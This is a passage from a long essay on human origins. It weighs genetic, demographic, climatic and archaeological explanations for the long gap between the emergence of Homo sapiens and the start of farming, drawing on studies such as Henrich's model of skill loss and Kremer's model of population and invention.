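Neubauer had answered an earlier version of this argument by pointing to Jebel Irhoud, where people had large brains and modern faces long before braincases became round. His answer is not decisive either, because early faces had a fairly modern shape but were bigger, and Zollikofer and colleagues think their size, more than their shape, stretched the skull. They had no scans of the Jebel Irhoud fossils to check this.

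Another approach is to ask whether braincase roundness is related to thinking in people alive today. Molz, Eising and colleagues (2024), in *Imaging genomics reveals genetic architecture of the globular human braincase*, used brain scans to measure the braincase shape of 33,951 British adults of European ancestry. They scored each person by where their braincase fell on a line between the average Neanderthal shape and the average modern human shape. They found 28 regions of the genome containing DNA variants associated with these scores.

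Genetic variants for roundness had no significant overlap with variants for general cognitive performance. They had some overlap with variants for reading and language skills, with a genetic correlation of 0.17, which means the two traits share only about 3 percent of their genetic variation (0.17 squared). The closest links within the brain were with the fluid-filled ventricles and certain bundles of nerve fibres. Molz and colleagues suggest that fluid pressure may help to shape the braincase as it grows.

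They also checked two Neanderthal variants that Gunz, Tilot and colleagues had linked to slightly less rounded braincases in a study of 4,468 people, *Neandertal Introgression Sheds Light on Modern Human Endocranial Globularity* (2019). These variants affect genes involved in making neurons and insulating nerve fibres, so the link had suggested that the brain caused the rounding. In the larger sample, both variants were still associated with less rounded braincases, but neither association was statistically significant.

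This is good evidence that a rounder head doesn't make someone noticeably cleverer today. It is weaker evidence about the past, because comparing living people can reveal only the effects of variants that some have and others lack. If a mutation that everyone now has made the brain both rounder and better at language, a study of this kind would miss it.

### Testing gene variants in the laboratory

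Mutations that everyone has are easier to find by comparing modern genomes with those of Neanderthals. Few of them alter proteins. Bolhuis and colleagues cite about 100 genes with such changes. Researchers can put the modern and Neanderthal versions of a gene into cells or animals and compare the effects.

Pinson and colleagues compared the modern human and Neanderthal versions of TKTL1, a gene for an enzyme, in *Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex of modern humans than Neanderthals* (2022). The two versions of the enzyme differ in a single amino acid, one of the units that make up proteins. Adding the modern version to the brains of mouse and ferret embryos increased the number of basal radial glia, a type of cell that gives rise to neurons. The Neanderthal version had no such effect. The researchers also edited human stem cells to carry the Neanderthal version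 and grew them into organoids, small clumps of tissue that imitate the early stages of a brain. These organoids had fewer basal radial glia and fewer neurons than organoids with the modern version.

Herai and colleagues (2023) objected that a small proportion of people alive today have the Neanderthal version of TKTL1, with no obvious ill effects. Pinson's group replied that they had known about these people, that their experiments showed an effect on the developing brain, and that whether the effect lasts into adulthood was a separate question. That is the question that matters for the delay, because if people with the Neanderthal version lead ordinary lives and learn to read like anybody else, the modern version can't have been necessary for civilisation.

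NOVA1 is a more promising gene in this respect, because almost nobody has the older version. It controls how neurons edit the genetic messages from which they make proteins. Trujillo and colleagues (2021) reported in *Reintroduction of the archaic variant of NOVA1 in cortical organoids alters neurodevelopment* that organoids with the older version were smaller and rougher, and that their neurons connected and fired differently. Maricic and colleagues (2021) suspected that the gene editing used to make the organoids had accidentally deleted part of one copy of NOVA1 in some cells, which might have caused the differences. Trujillo's group rejected this.

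Tajima and colleagues then put the modern version into mice, in *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications* (2025). The mice were healthy, but the pups made different calls when separated from their mothers, and the adult males made different calls to females. The researchers also found only six people without the modern version in a database of more than 650,000. The change therefore has some effect in a living animal, although mouse calls are mostly inborn and very unlike speech.

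Even if further experiments confirm all these effects, they may have nothing to do with the delay. The ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans separated more than 500,000 years ago. A mutation that we have and Neanderthals lacked could have spread at any time since then, including the 200,000 years or more before the Jebel Irhoud people lived. It could explain why people 200,000 years ago behaved differently from people 50,000 years ago only if the earlier people lacked it, and nobody has recovered DNA from *Homo sapiens* that old.

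### What living populations share

Renfrew's argument from migration also limits how much late genetic change can explain, because abilities shared by all living populations probably arose before those populations separated.

Estimates of when the ancestors of present-day populations first separated vary widely. Ragsdale and colleagues (2023), in *A weakly structured stem for human origins in Africa*, put the earliest separation at 120,000 to 135,000 years ago. Schlebusch and colleagues (2017) used the genome of a boy who lived in southern Africa about 2,000 years ago to estimate that his ancestors separated from those of other people 260,000 to 350,000 years ago. The estimates depend partly on how much the separating groups continued to mix, which is difficult to reconstruct.

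Children from all these populations learn to read, do arithmetic and use computers if they have the chance. If the populations separated at the later date, the innate abilities needed for this could have evolved as recently as about 120,000 years ago. Those abilities would then have had up to 195,000 years to evolve after Jebel Irhoud, or nearly two thirds of the delay before farming. With Schlebusch's dates, they would have had at most about 55,000 years.

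The limit isn't absolute, because a useful mutation could have spread between groups through intermarriage, though this is less likely for groups that lived far apart. *A genomic history of Aboriginal Australia* (Malaspinas and colleagues, 2016) estimated that the ancestors of Aboriginal Australians and Papuans separated from those of Europeans and Asians between 51,000 and 72,000 years ago. Yet people in New Guinea were farming by about 7,000 years ago, apparently without having learned it from others. People in Central America also invented writing independently, tens of thousands of years after their ancestors separated from those of the Mesopotamians.

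Klein's date of 50,000 years ago is therefore barely possible, because the mutation must have spread throughout Africa and reached the ancestors of Papuans before they left for Australia and New Guinea. Berwick and Chomsky's proposal fits the migration dates more easily, because it puts Merge before the main migration out of Africa. Tattersall's fits most easily, because an invention can pass between groups without intermarriage. But none of these proposals explains the delay during the last 50,000 years. The people who reached New Guinea had whatever innate abilities farming requires, yet their descendants took more than 40,000 years to start farming.

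Separate populations could also have changed in similar ways because they faced similar conditions, as may have happened with the shape of the braincase. *Pan‐Africanism vs. single‐origin of Homo sapiens* reports that living populations largely share the rounded form, yet by Neubauer's dates, it was complete only after some of them had begun to separate. Either interbreeding spread the genes for it, or the braincase became rounder independently in several populations. In that case, a widespread change in habits, such as cooking or grinding food more thoroughly, would be a natural explanation.

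Brains could likewise have changed in parallel if many variants that our common ancestors already had became slightly more common in each population. This wouldn't require the same mutation to arise several times, but it would require selection to have acted in the same direction in New Guinea, Mexico and Mesopotamia, with similar results.

### Selection since farming began

People continued to evolve after they began to farm. In *Pervasive findings of directional selection realize the promise of ancient DNA to elucidate human adaptation*, a 2024 preprint, Akbari and colleagues compared DNA from 8,433 people who lived in Europe and western Asia during the last 14,000 years with DNA from 6,510 people living now. They looked for variants whose frequency had changed more consistently than chance or migration would explain, and found 347 places in the genome where selection had almost certainly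 acted. Many of these affect immunity or diet. For example, the variant for blood group B rose from almost zero to about 8 percent in 6,000 years.

They also used polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many variants to predict a trait. Variants associated today with higher intelligence test scores, more schooling and higher household income had become more common over the period. This is the most direct evidence so far that selection might have acted on traits related to learning after brains reached their modern size.

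The researchers caution that they don't know which traits selection was favouring. There were no intelligence tests or schools in western Asia 9,000 years ago, and the same variants might have helped people in some other way, such as by improving their health or leading them to have children later. Much of what the score for schooling predicts comes from the home that parents provide rather than directly from a person's own genes. When geneticists compare siblings, who grow up in the same home, the association between individual variants and years of schooling shrinks by roughly half.

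Research on height gives another reason for caution. Several teams had used polygenic scores to argue that selection made northern Europeans taller. In 2019 two groups, led by Jeremy Berg and Mashaal Sohail, repeated the analysis with a larger and more uniform sample and found that most of the evidence disappeared. Slight differences in ancestry had been counted as effects on height in the earlier scores. Following one region through time, as Akbari and colleagues did, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Polygenic scores are also less accurate for people whose ancestry differs from that of the people used to construct them, so they can't support comparisons between populations.

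Even if the trend is real, it does little to explain why farming began. Most of the changes came after people in the region had started farming, so farming is more likely to have caused them than to have resulted from them. Selection in western Asia also had no effect on the people who began farming in New Guinea or Mexico.

### Whether brains shrank

Some researchers think the most recent change in the brain was a reduction in size. DeSilva and colleagues (2021), in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, statistically analysed measurements of nearly 1,000 fossil and recent skulls to find when the trend in brain size changed. They estimated that brains began to grow faster about 2.1 million years ago and again about 1.5 million years ago, then began to shrink about 3,000 years ago. They proposed that people in large societies could rely on one another's knowledge, much as ants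 in a large colony divide up their work, and so had less need for large brains, which use a lot of energy.

Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski disputed this in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction in brain size?* (2022). They pointed out that more than half the skulls came from the last 100 years, and only 23 came from the period when the shrinkage supposedly happened. Those 23 came from places such as England, China and Mali, where complex societies arose at different times. When they reanalysed the data, they found no reduction in brain size since the species appeared.

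DeSilva and colleagues (2023) replied that many other measurements also show smaller brains today than in the last ice age, although they agreed that the timing needs more work. The ice-age skulls that Tattersall listed also suggest that brains were larger then, but there were few of them, and people's bodies were larger too, which would account for some of the difference. Brains have probably shrunk a little since the ice age, but it is much less certain that they did so suddenly 3,000 years ago.

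If DeSilva's date is right, the shrinkage came more than 2,000 years after the first writing and well over 8,000 years after the first farms, so it could be a result of civilisation but not a cause.

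## The view that population and climate set the timing

If people's innate abilities changed little during the delay, external conditions may have determined when they began to farm. The two usual candidates are the number of people who could learn from one another and the climate. On this view, foragers 100,000 years ago could have learned anything that people learn today, but too few of them were in contact to maintain difficult skills, and the climate was too unstable for crops. This would also explain why people kept so little of what they learned, a question Pope left open.

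### How a small population loses skills

The best-known model of this kind is in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004). In the model, everyone learns a craft, such as making fishing nets, by copying the most skilled person. Most learners end up worse than their teacher, but a few do better through luck or a successful experiment. If there are many learners, the best of them will probably outdo the teacher, and the next generation will have a better example to copy. If there are few, even the best will probably fall short, and the craft will get worse with each generation.

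In Henrich's model, *N* is the number of learners, α is the amount of skill they typically lose in copying, and β measures how widely their results vary. Henrich assumed that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good results. Its average is 0.577β above the most common result, and the best of *N* results is, on average, β ln *N* above that average, where ln is the natural logarithm.

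Suppose the average skill is now *z*. The best person's skill is then about *z* + β ln *N*. The most common result among those who copy that person is α lower, and their average is 0.577β above the most common result. The new average is therefore

*z* + β ln *N* − α + 0.577β,

and the change in one generation is

Δ*z* = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

Losses in copying always lower the average, and the second term always raises it. Variation between learners helps because it gives the next generation more chance of finding an unusually good example. Skill stays level when the two terms cancel out, which happens at a critical population of

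*N*\* = e^(α/β − 0.577).

If α is five times β for one craft, the critical population is about 83 learners. If α is seven times β for another, it is about 616. A society with 200 learners would therefore get better at the first craft and worse at the second, even though everyone in it was equally clever.

The model explains stagnation in skills better than slow improvement. In a craft with a ratio of seven and 1,000 learners, average skill rises by about half of β each generation, which is far too fast for a delay of more than 10,000 generations. The model could fit the delay if populations stayed below the critical size for important skills, or kept falling below it. Alternatively, crafts may get harder to copy as they improve, so that α rises until progress stops. Technology would then stay much the same until the population grew.

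The logarithm also limits what a larger population can do. A thousand learners can maintain crafts with a ratio of up to about 7.5, and a million learners can maintain crafts with a ratio of up to about 14.4, which is less than double. Whether that increase is enough to get from stone tools to cities depends on the values of α and β for real crafts, which Henrich hoped archaeologists would estimate by experiment.

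### What happened in Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain the history of Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and spear-throwers. Bone tools also became rarer in Tasmania over several thousand years and disappeared from the archaeological record about 3,500 years ago.

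Henrich started from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians and excluded children, older people, and the sex that didn't practise a given craft, which left about 800 learners. By his formula, they could maintain crafts with a ratio of up to about 7.3. He argued that isolation had reduced the number of learners below the critical population for the harder crafts, but not for the easier ones. This would explain why stone tools seem to have improved slightly while other tools disappeared.

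Some archaeologists thought that the Tasmanians had given up tools because they were of little use in a cold maritime climate. Henrich answered by comparing them with the foragers of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, which is even colder. The Fuegians had bows, nets, sewn clothing and durable bark canoes. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. The Fuegians were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and were in contact with larger groups to the north.

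Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute how much the Tasmanians lost. They say that bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. The Tasmanians went on weaving baskets and building canoes and waterproof shelters, all of which are harder. If isolation removed the most difficult skills first, the Tasmanians should have stopped making baskets before they stopped making bone points.

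This objection seriously weakens Henrich's use of the case. Henrich had conceded that the Tasmanians might never have had some of the missing tools, and he thought this would be just as puzzling, since foragers in similar places had them. But a failure to invent a tool has many more possible causes than the loss of one, so it is weaker evidence for his model.

### Contact between groups

Foragers live in bands that are too small to maintain difficult crafts alone, so the survival of these crafts depends heavily on how often people from different bands meet. Powell, Shennan and Thomas simulated this in *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior* (2009). Each child in their model first learned from a parent and could then learn from someone else, usually one of the more skilled adults. People could also move between groups.

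In one simulation, groups were ten times as densely packed in one half of the map as in the other. After 100 generations, people in the crowded half were more skilled, even though migrants could cross between the halves. Longer journeys between groups had a similar effect to crowding. Once there were about 50 groups, adding more made little difference, so contact mattered more than total population. *Cultural evolution and population density* (2009), a blog post about the research, compares neighbouring groups to a computer backup, because a group that loses a technique can relearn it from its neighbours.

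Powell and his colleagues wanted to explain why ornaments and complex tools appeared in southern Africa about 90,000 to 70,000 years ago, disappeared, and became common again much later. They also asked why similar objects became common at different times elsewhere, including in Europe about 45,000 years ago. Their genetic estimates suggested that Europe at that time was about as densely populated as sub-Saharan Africa had been when such objects first appeared there. They concluded that population could explain the pattern without any improvement in people's brains, although, according to the archaeology news site Stone Pages, they did not rule out such an improvement.

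A hundred generations is only 2,000 to 3,000 years, so the simulation shows that skills can respond quickly to a change in density. Low density can explain a delay of 100,000 years or more only if people were thinly spread for nearly all of that time or their numbers kept collapsing.

Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009), in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, suggested one possible reason the early African objects disappeared. In their account, better weapons let people catch more animals, so the population grew. But the hunters eventually killed too much of their prey, and both the population and its technology collapsed. This explanation needs independent evidence that prey became scarce at the right times.

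### Testing the link between population and technology

Collard, Vaesen and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *The empirical case against the 'demographic turn' in Palaeolithic archaeology* that archaeologists often used population size to explain both increases and decreases in the complexity of tools and art. Vaesen and his colleagues objected to both the assumptions behind this explanation and the evidence for it.

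Henrich's result depends on learners seeking out skilled people. In simulations where children copy only their parents, or everyone copies the most common behaviour, larger populations are no more skilled than smaller ones. Vaesen and his colleagues cited several studies of small societies in which people learned mainly from their parents.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a reply published later that year, pointed out that the 2004 paper had already dealt with parents. If learners copy the best person a share *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, the change becomes

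Δ*z* = *p*[−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)].

The critical population is the same for any value of *p* above zero; a lower *p* only makes skill change more slowly. Henrich and his colleagues added that people often learn from their parents first and from better practitioners later. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters and respected shamans.

Learning from parents need not break the link with population. But in this formula nothing changes when *p* is zero, so it assumes that children who copy their parents lose no skill on average. That assumption is generous, because those who copy an expert usually do lose some. If both kinds of learner lost the same amount, a society that relied mostly on parents would need a considerably larger population to maintain the same craft.

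The two sides also disagreed about the genetic evidence. Vaesen and his colleagues cited newer estimates in which the African population was shrinking between 90,000 and 75,000 years ago, and Europe's was at a historic low when the new tools and ornaments appeared there. Henrich and his colleagues replied that such estimates reflect how divided a population is as well as its size. When groups rarely mix, their genes look like those of a larger population, but their isolation makes it harder for them to preserve skills. An apparent fall in population could therefore reflect more contact between groups, which would help technology. This is a good reason to distrust the newer estimates, but it also makes the older ones Powell used less convincing. Powell's team had tried to limit the problem by using only regions with evidence of mixing.

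Studies of recent societies avoid the uncertainty about ancient populations. Vaesen and his colleagues found eight that compared population size with at least one other explanation for complex technology, such as the risk of food shortages or how often people moved camp. Two of them found that larger populations had more complex tools. One covered ten fishing and farming societies in Oceania, and the other 45 small food-producing societies. The remaining six found no effect of population after accounting for the alternatives, and in four of these only environmental risk mattered.

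Henrich and his colleagues objected that many of the negative studies used census figures for societies in close contact with their neighbours. Their theory depends on the number of people who share information, which may have little to do with the size of any one ethnic group. In prehistoric Texas, for instance, the variety of stone points was unrelated to estimates of local population. But the bow and arrow had reached the region from elsewhere, so counting only local people would leave out those who had developed it.

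The distinction between population size and contact is right, but it makes the theory harder to refute. Unless researchers measure contact in advance, they can always explain a small society with complex tools by supposing that it learned from its neighbours, and a large society with simple tools by supposing that its people seldom met.

Experiments can directly control how many people each person can learn from. Derex and colleagues (2013) had groups of 2 to 16 men play a computer game in which they could copy one another's designs for an arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net. Larger groups were better at preserving the complicated design and improving on both. The experiment shows that group size can have this effect when people can see whose design is best, but it can't establish how many people an ancient forager learned from.

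Vaesen, Collard and colleagues later narrowed the disagreement in *Reply to Henrich et al* (2016). They said they had denied only that population size explains the patterns archaeologists had attributed to it, not that it matters to culture. The experiments and models support the claim that population size matters to culture better than any archaeological evidence supports the claim that it explains those patterns.

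### More people, more ideas

Population could also matter because more people means more inventors. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, the economist Michael Kremer (1993) assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something and that everyone can use the result. He also assumed that the food supply limited population for most of history. In his model, more people produced better technology, which fed more people, who produced still better technology.

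In the simplest version, the percentage rate of population growth is proportional to the population, *P*. The number of people added each year is therefore proportional to the population squared:

d*P*/d*t* = *kP*²,

where *k* is a constant. With ordinary exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. In Kremer's model, twice as many people have ideas twice as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 100,000 years, the total time for all the doublings is

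100,000 + 50,000 + 25,000 + … = 200,000 years.

After 175,000 years the population is only eight times its original size. It reaches about a thousand times its original size less than 25,000 years later. Just before 200,000 years it grows without limit, which is impossible. Kremer's fuller model avoids this because people in it have fewer children once they become rich enough.

Under the model, we should therefore expect a long delay followed by rapid change, even if the brain and the climate stay constant. If the first doubling took 150,000 years, the explosion would come after 300,000 years, which is close to the age of our species. But we can produce almost any delay by choosing the length of the first doubling, so this match is a weak test of the model.

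Kremer found a better test in the rising seas that cut off the Americas from Eurasia and Africa, Australia from its neighbours, and Tasmania from Australia. If population drives invention, regions with land for more people should have progressed faster. By 1500, Eurasia and Africa together had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas and then Australia. Tasmania had the simplest technology of the four. On nearby Flinders Island, which is tiny, people had died out thousands of years earlier.

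The ranking fits his prediction, but it compares only five places, which also had very different plants and animals. Eurasia had wild wheat, horses and cattle, while Australia had nothing comparable. Such differences could have produced much of the ranking even if population had no effect on invention.

If Kremer is right, we should measure the delay in lives as well as years. The Population Reference Bureau, a research organisation in Washington, estimates that about 117 billion humans have been born, about 9 billion of them before 8000 BC. The period before farming thus covers 96 percent of the species' existence but only about 8 percent of its births. These figures depend on guesses about ancient populations and birth rates. If the population had averaged one million for 300,000 years, and births each year had equalled 5 percent of the population, there would have been 15 billion births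 before farming, or about 12 percent of the total.

If everyone is equally likely to have a useful idea, people before farming would have had only about a tenth of all useful ideas, and they would have found it harder to share and preserve them. The long delay is therefore much less surprising when measured in births rather than years. Even so, the 9 billion births before farming outnumber the people alive today, so a shortage of inventors can't be the whole explanation unless most inventions were soon lost.

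Slow growth alone cannot explain why there were so few people. Ten thousand people increasing by 0.1% a year would pass eight billion in about 14,000 years. Food, disease, violence or the climate must have kept numbers down, and whichever it was would be a more basic cause of the delay than the small population itself.

### Farming in an ice age

In *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* (2001), Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued that climate was the main obstacle to farming. The Pleistocene is the geological epoch that includes the ice ages, and the Holocene is the warmer epoch that began when the last ice age ended 11,700 years ago.

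Ice cores from Greenland show that the climate of the last ice age was unstable as well as cold. Temperatures there repeatedly rose by about 10°C within a few decades. Foragers can respond to such a change by moving or eating something else, but farmers depend on a few crops and need to know roughly when to plant them. Turning a wild grass into a good crop also takes many generations of people, and a group that had begun could lose its progress when the local climate changed.

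Carbon dioxide was scarce too. Its concentration fell to 180 to 200 parts per million in the coldest part of the ice age, compared with about 260 at the start of the Holocene. The plant biologist Rowan Sage (1995) estimated that such an increase would make plants such as wheat and rice 25 to 50 percent more productive. Unlike the cold, the shortage affected the whole world, including the tropics.

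The shortage of carbon dioxide probably did not prevent all farming. Maize and millet concentrate carbon dioxide inside their leaves, so a shortage harms them much less. If carbon dioxide had been the only obstacle, people might have started farming these plants during the ice age. They began to cultivate them only in the Holocene, which suggests that dry and unstable weather mattered more.

Richerson and his co-authors called farming "mandatory" in the Holocene because farmers can feed more people from the same land than foragers can. Once some groups farmed, they could outnumber and displace their neighbours. Yet most people in Australia and California remained foragers until Europeans arrived, so the pressure to farm must sometimes have acted very slowly.

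### Several beginnings and an earlier warm period

People began farming separately in at least seven regions. The dates are approximate, and archaeologists disagree about how much cultivation counts as farming.

| Region | Some early crops | Start of farming (years ago) |
|---|---|---|
| South-west Asia | Wheat, barley, lentils | 11,500 |
| China | Rice, millet | 10,000 to 8,000 |
| Mexico | Squash, maize | 10,000 to 9,000 |
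| South America | Squash, quinoa, potatoes | 10,000 to 7,000 |
| New Guinea | Bananas, taro, yams | 7,000 |
| Eastern North America | Squash, sunflowers | 5,000 |
| West Africa | Pearl millet | 4,500 |

All of these dates fall after the ice age, which would be a strange coincidence if nothing connected them. If the four cases outside the Americas had each been equally likely to begin at any time in the last 50,000 years, the chance that all four would begin in the last 11,700 years would be (11,700 / 50,000)⁴, or about one in 330. This calculation excludes the three American cases because people reached the Americas much later than the other regions.

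Climate is a natural explanation, since it changed everywhere at about the same time and didn't require people on different continents to meet. The calculation doesn't rule out that knowledge accumulated gradually, which would also make a late start more likely than an early one. But knowledge should have grown at different speeds in separate populations. Kremer's model has the same difficulty. It predicts long gaps between when large and small populations began farming, yet people in Mexico began within about 2,500 years of people in south-west Asia.

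Climate doesn't explain the remaining differences. People in west Africa began farming about 7,000 years after people in south-west Asia, although the ice age had ended for both. Local plants, how well people could live by foraging, and the number of people to feed may all have mattered.

The strongest evidence against a purely climatic explanation comes from the previous warm period, between about 130,000 and 115,000 years ago. The world was at least as warm then as in the centuries just before industrialisation, with about as much carbon dioxide in the air. *Homo sapiens* was living in Africa and, for part of the time, in south-west Asia, where wild cereals grow. Yet archaeologists have found no sign of farming from that period.

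The warm period lasted longer than the Holocene has so far, and the Holocene has been long enough for people to go from the first farms to space travel. Some early attempts at gardening may have left no trace, but a comparable growth of villages and domesticated crops would be hard to miss. A warm climate was clearly not enough for farming to develop, though it may have been necessary.

People at the start of the Holocene therefore probably had something that people 125,000 years ago lacked. They knew more about the relevant plants. At Ohalo II, a camp in Israel, people were already gathering wild wheat and barley and grinding the grain about 23,000 years ago. The population may also have been larger and better connected. Either difference would help explain why farming in south-west Asia began within a few centuries of the end of the ice age, but no farming began during the 15,000 years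 of the earlier warm period.

This evidence is also compatible with late innate change, if brains improved between the two warm periods. The separation of living populations makes such a change unlikely in the last 50,000 years, but it could have happened earlier. Climate is most useful for explaining the delay during those last 50,000 years, most of which fell in an ice age. To explain why civilisation did not arise in the earlier warm period, we have to suppose that people then had either less accumulated culture or less capable brains.

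### Why people could accumulate culture at all

Henrich's model treats people's ability to learn as fixed, but α and β depend on the learner as well as the craft. Suppose a genetic change made people better at copying, so that the ratio for some craft fell from seven to five. The critical population would fall from 616 to 83. In a population of 200 learners, the craft would then improve instead of deteriorating, just as it would if the population had grown to well over 616. An archaeologist who saw only better tools could not tell which had happened. A cultural improvement in teaching, of the kind Heyes proposes, would look the same.

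The model also doesn't explain why only humans accumulated so much technology. Some evidence suggests that social contact matters in other apes too. Henrich cites research by Carel van Schaik and colleagues (2003), who found that orangutans had more cultural behaviours in places where they had more chances to associate with orangutans outside their close family. Food scarcity and free time did not predict the number of behaviours. But chimpanzees have more genetic diversity than people, which suggests that they were once at least as numerous, although divided populations can make such estimates too high. Even chimpanzees that have many others around them don't accumulate technology as people do.

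Henrich calls a society's shared stock of minds and knowledge its collective brain. He discussed how it might have started in a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*. A larger brain uses more energy, and an animal can use that brain either to solve problems alone or to learn from others. If the others know little, learning from them brings little benefit, so selection won't favour a brain that specialises in it. But without such brains, the group will never accumulate much worth learning.

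He thinks our ancestors escaped this trap two or three million years ago because several conditions came together. The climate was changing too fast for genes to keep up, but slowly enough for a parent's knowledge to remain useful. Our ancestors had hands that could use tools, and they may have lived on the savanna in groups of a few hundred for protection against predators. In groups that large, someone nearby would have been more likely to be doing something worth copying.

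The list is plausible, but baboons also have capable hands, live on the savanna, sometimes gather in groups of hundreds, and went through the same changes in climate. Henrich adds that our ancestors were already large-brained primates, and that condition must account for much of the difference between them and baboons.

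## Whether the archaeological record shows what early people could do

Klein, Tattersall and Powell disagree about why ornaments and complex tools appeared so late, but they all start from the dates of objects that have survived. Few elaborate objects survive from before about 50,000 years ago, and Klein's case for a late mutation also depends on inferring from this that people before then were unable to make them.

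To judge this step, we need to distinguish capacity, practice and preservation. Capacity is what people could do if they had a reason, the materials and someone to learn from. Practice is what they did. Preservation is whether any trace of it survived for archaeologists to find. People in ancient Rome had the capacity for photography but didn't practise it, and a society that carved only wood could have had a long artistic tradition without leaving any evidence of it.

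The anthropologist Duncan Stibbard-Hawkes (2025), in *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition*, points out that even if only modern minds can produce ivory figurines, people who made none may still have had modern minds. The absence of such artefacts therefore doesn't prove that people lacked modern minds, but it could make this more likely if people capable of making them would very likely have left some behind.

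Suppose that a capable population has a probability *q* of leaving a recognisable object that somebody later finds. If there were *n* such populations and they were independent of one another, the chance of finding nothing from any of them is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. People without the capacity would certainly leave nothing, so an empty record multiplies the odds in favour of incapacity by

1 / (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If *q* is 5 percent, an empty record from one population multiplies the odds by only 1.05. Empty records from 100 populations multiply them by about 170. But neighbouring groups often use the same materials and follow the same customs, so 100 groups may amount to far fewer independent cases.

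### From a revolution to a mosaic

For a long time, archaeologists dug far more intensively in Europe than in Africa, and most of them thought that modern behaviour appeared suddenly in Europe about 50,000 years ago. *Expanding the causal menu* describes this sudden appearance as an "explosion" or "revolution". The European evidence was impressive, because within several thousand years of arriving there, people were painting caves, carving ivory figures and burying some of their dead with ornaments.

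Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks challenged this picture in 2000. According to The Conversation's *The revolution that wasn't*, they called it Eurocentric and argued that the supposed novelties already existed in the African Middle Stone Age, between about 280,000 and 50,000 years ago. In their account, people in Africa took up blades, pigments, bone tools and long-distance exchange at different times and in different places.

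Later finds have generally supported them. *Earliest Stone-Tipped Projectiles from the Ethiopian Rift Date to >279,000 Years Ago* describes weapons nearly as old as the Jebel Irhoud fossils. It also reports that the people of Herto used obsidian, a volcanic glass, from as far as 289 kilometres away, and that someone carefully removed the flesh from three skulls there. Stibbard-Hawkes lists ochre use in Kenya about 295,000 years ago and pierced shell beads in north Africa at least 142,000 years ago. The ochre is the weaker sign of symbolism, because people can also use it as glue, camouflage or insect repellent.

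Two sites on the south coast of South Africa provide some of the best evidence. At Blombos Cave, people engraved geometric patterns on pieces of ochre between 75,000 and 80,000 years ago. Similar patterns occur on more than one piece, so they are unlikely to be accidental scratches. At Pinnacle Point, a group of caves, people heated stone before working it, because controlled heating makes some kinds of stone easier to flake. They were doing this by 72,000 years ago, and perhaps by 164,000 years ago.

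*The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language* describes this kind of heating as one of very few Palaeolithic techniques that almost certainly required symbolic planning. That claim seems too strong, because an apprentice might learn to heat stone by watching and practising. The engravings are better evidence of symbolism, although nobody knows what they meant. Both sites are strong evidence against a revolution that began in Europe.

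In *The revolution that still isn't*, Scerri and Will (2023) reviewed the African evidence region by region. They found that innovations appeared in different regions at different times and lasted for different periods, with long stretches of little change. They found no point at which a complete package of modern behaviour appeared, and no steady accumulation across the continent. They concluded that people had similar mental capacities throughout but expressed them differently, largely because populations differed in size and in how much contact they had with each other.

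A genetic change doesn't easily explain this pattern, because a population that stops making beads would still have the mutation that supposedly let it make them. However, patchy excavation would also make innovations seem to come and go, and large parts of Africa remain poorly explored. The pattern is therefore better evidence against a single revolution than for the exact history of any one practice.

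### The best remaining case for a late change

Kelly, Mackie and Kandel (2023) argue that people began to make many more symbolic objects after 45,000 years ago, and that the decay of older objects can't explain the increase. They provisionally assume that people who can express themselves symbolically in perishable materials will also do so in durable ones. They place the capacity much earlier, between 195,000 and 130,000 years ago. If they are right, most of the increase came from a change in practice. Their dates still leave 120,000 to 185,000 years after Jebel Irhoud for the capacity to have evolved.

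Another argument relies on how often people improved their tools. *The mystery of language evolution* accepts that even complicated stone tools tell us little about language. It argues from the pace of change instead, saying that a long period with few refinements followed each new technology and that continual improvement began only recently. It calls the traces left by the earliest *Homo sapiens* in Africa "remarkably archaic". *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language* interprets the record as showing continual additions from about 100,000 years ago.

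A long period of little change in stone tools is better evidence of limited ability than an absence of beads, because stone doesn't rot. If stone tools hardly changed for tens of thousands of years, people did keep making much the same ones. But they may have been able to make others. Crafts can stagnate when learners are few or isolated, and two similar stone points may have belonged to very different weapons whose wood, glue and bindings have decayed.

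### What three recent peoples would leave behind

Stibbard-Hawkes examined inventories of almost everything that three African foraging peoples made and used in the twentieth century, to estimate how much a capable people leaves behind. The inventories list 256 kinds of object. All three peoples have complex languages, myths, rituals and music, so nobody can reasonably doubt their capacity.

He listed each object's materials and recorded whether any would normally last. He classed stone, bone, shell and metal as durable, but not wood, leather, seeds or most other plant and animal materials. He counted an object as possible evidence of symbolism if it was an ornament, musical instrument or toy, or had decoration with no practical use. He then used a statistical model to estimate the chance that an object would contain a durable part. The percentages below exclude objects with traded materials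 such as iron, glass and plastic, which people in the distant past didn't have.

| People | Kinds of object in the inventory | Chance of a durable part, any object | Chance of a durable part, symbolic objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza, Tanzania | 90 | 17 percent | 13 percent |
| Mbuti, Congo | 97 | 8 percent | 6 percent |
| G//ana, Botswana | 69 | 24 percent | 34 percent |

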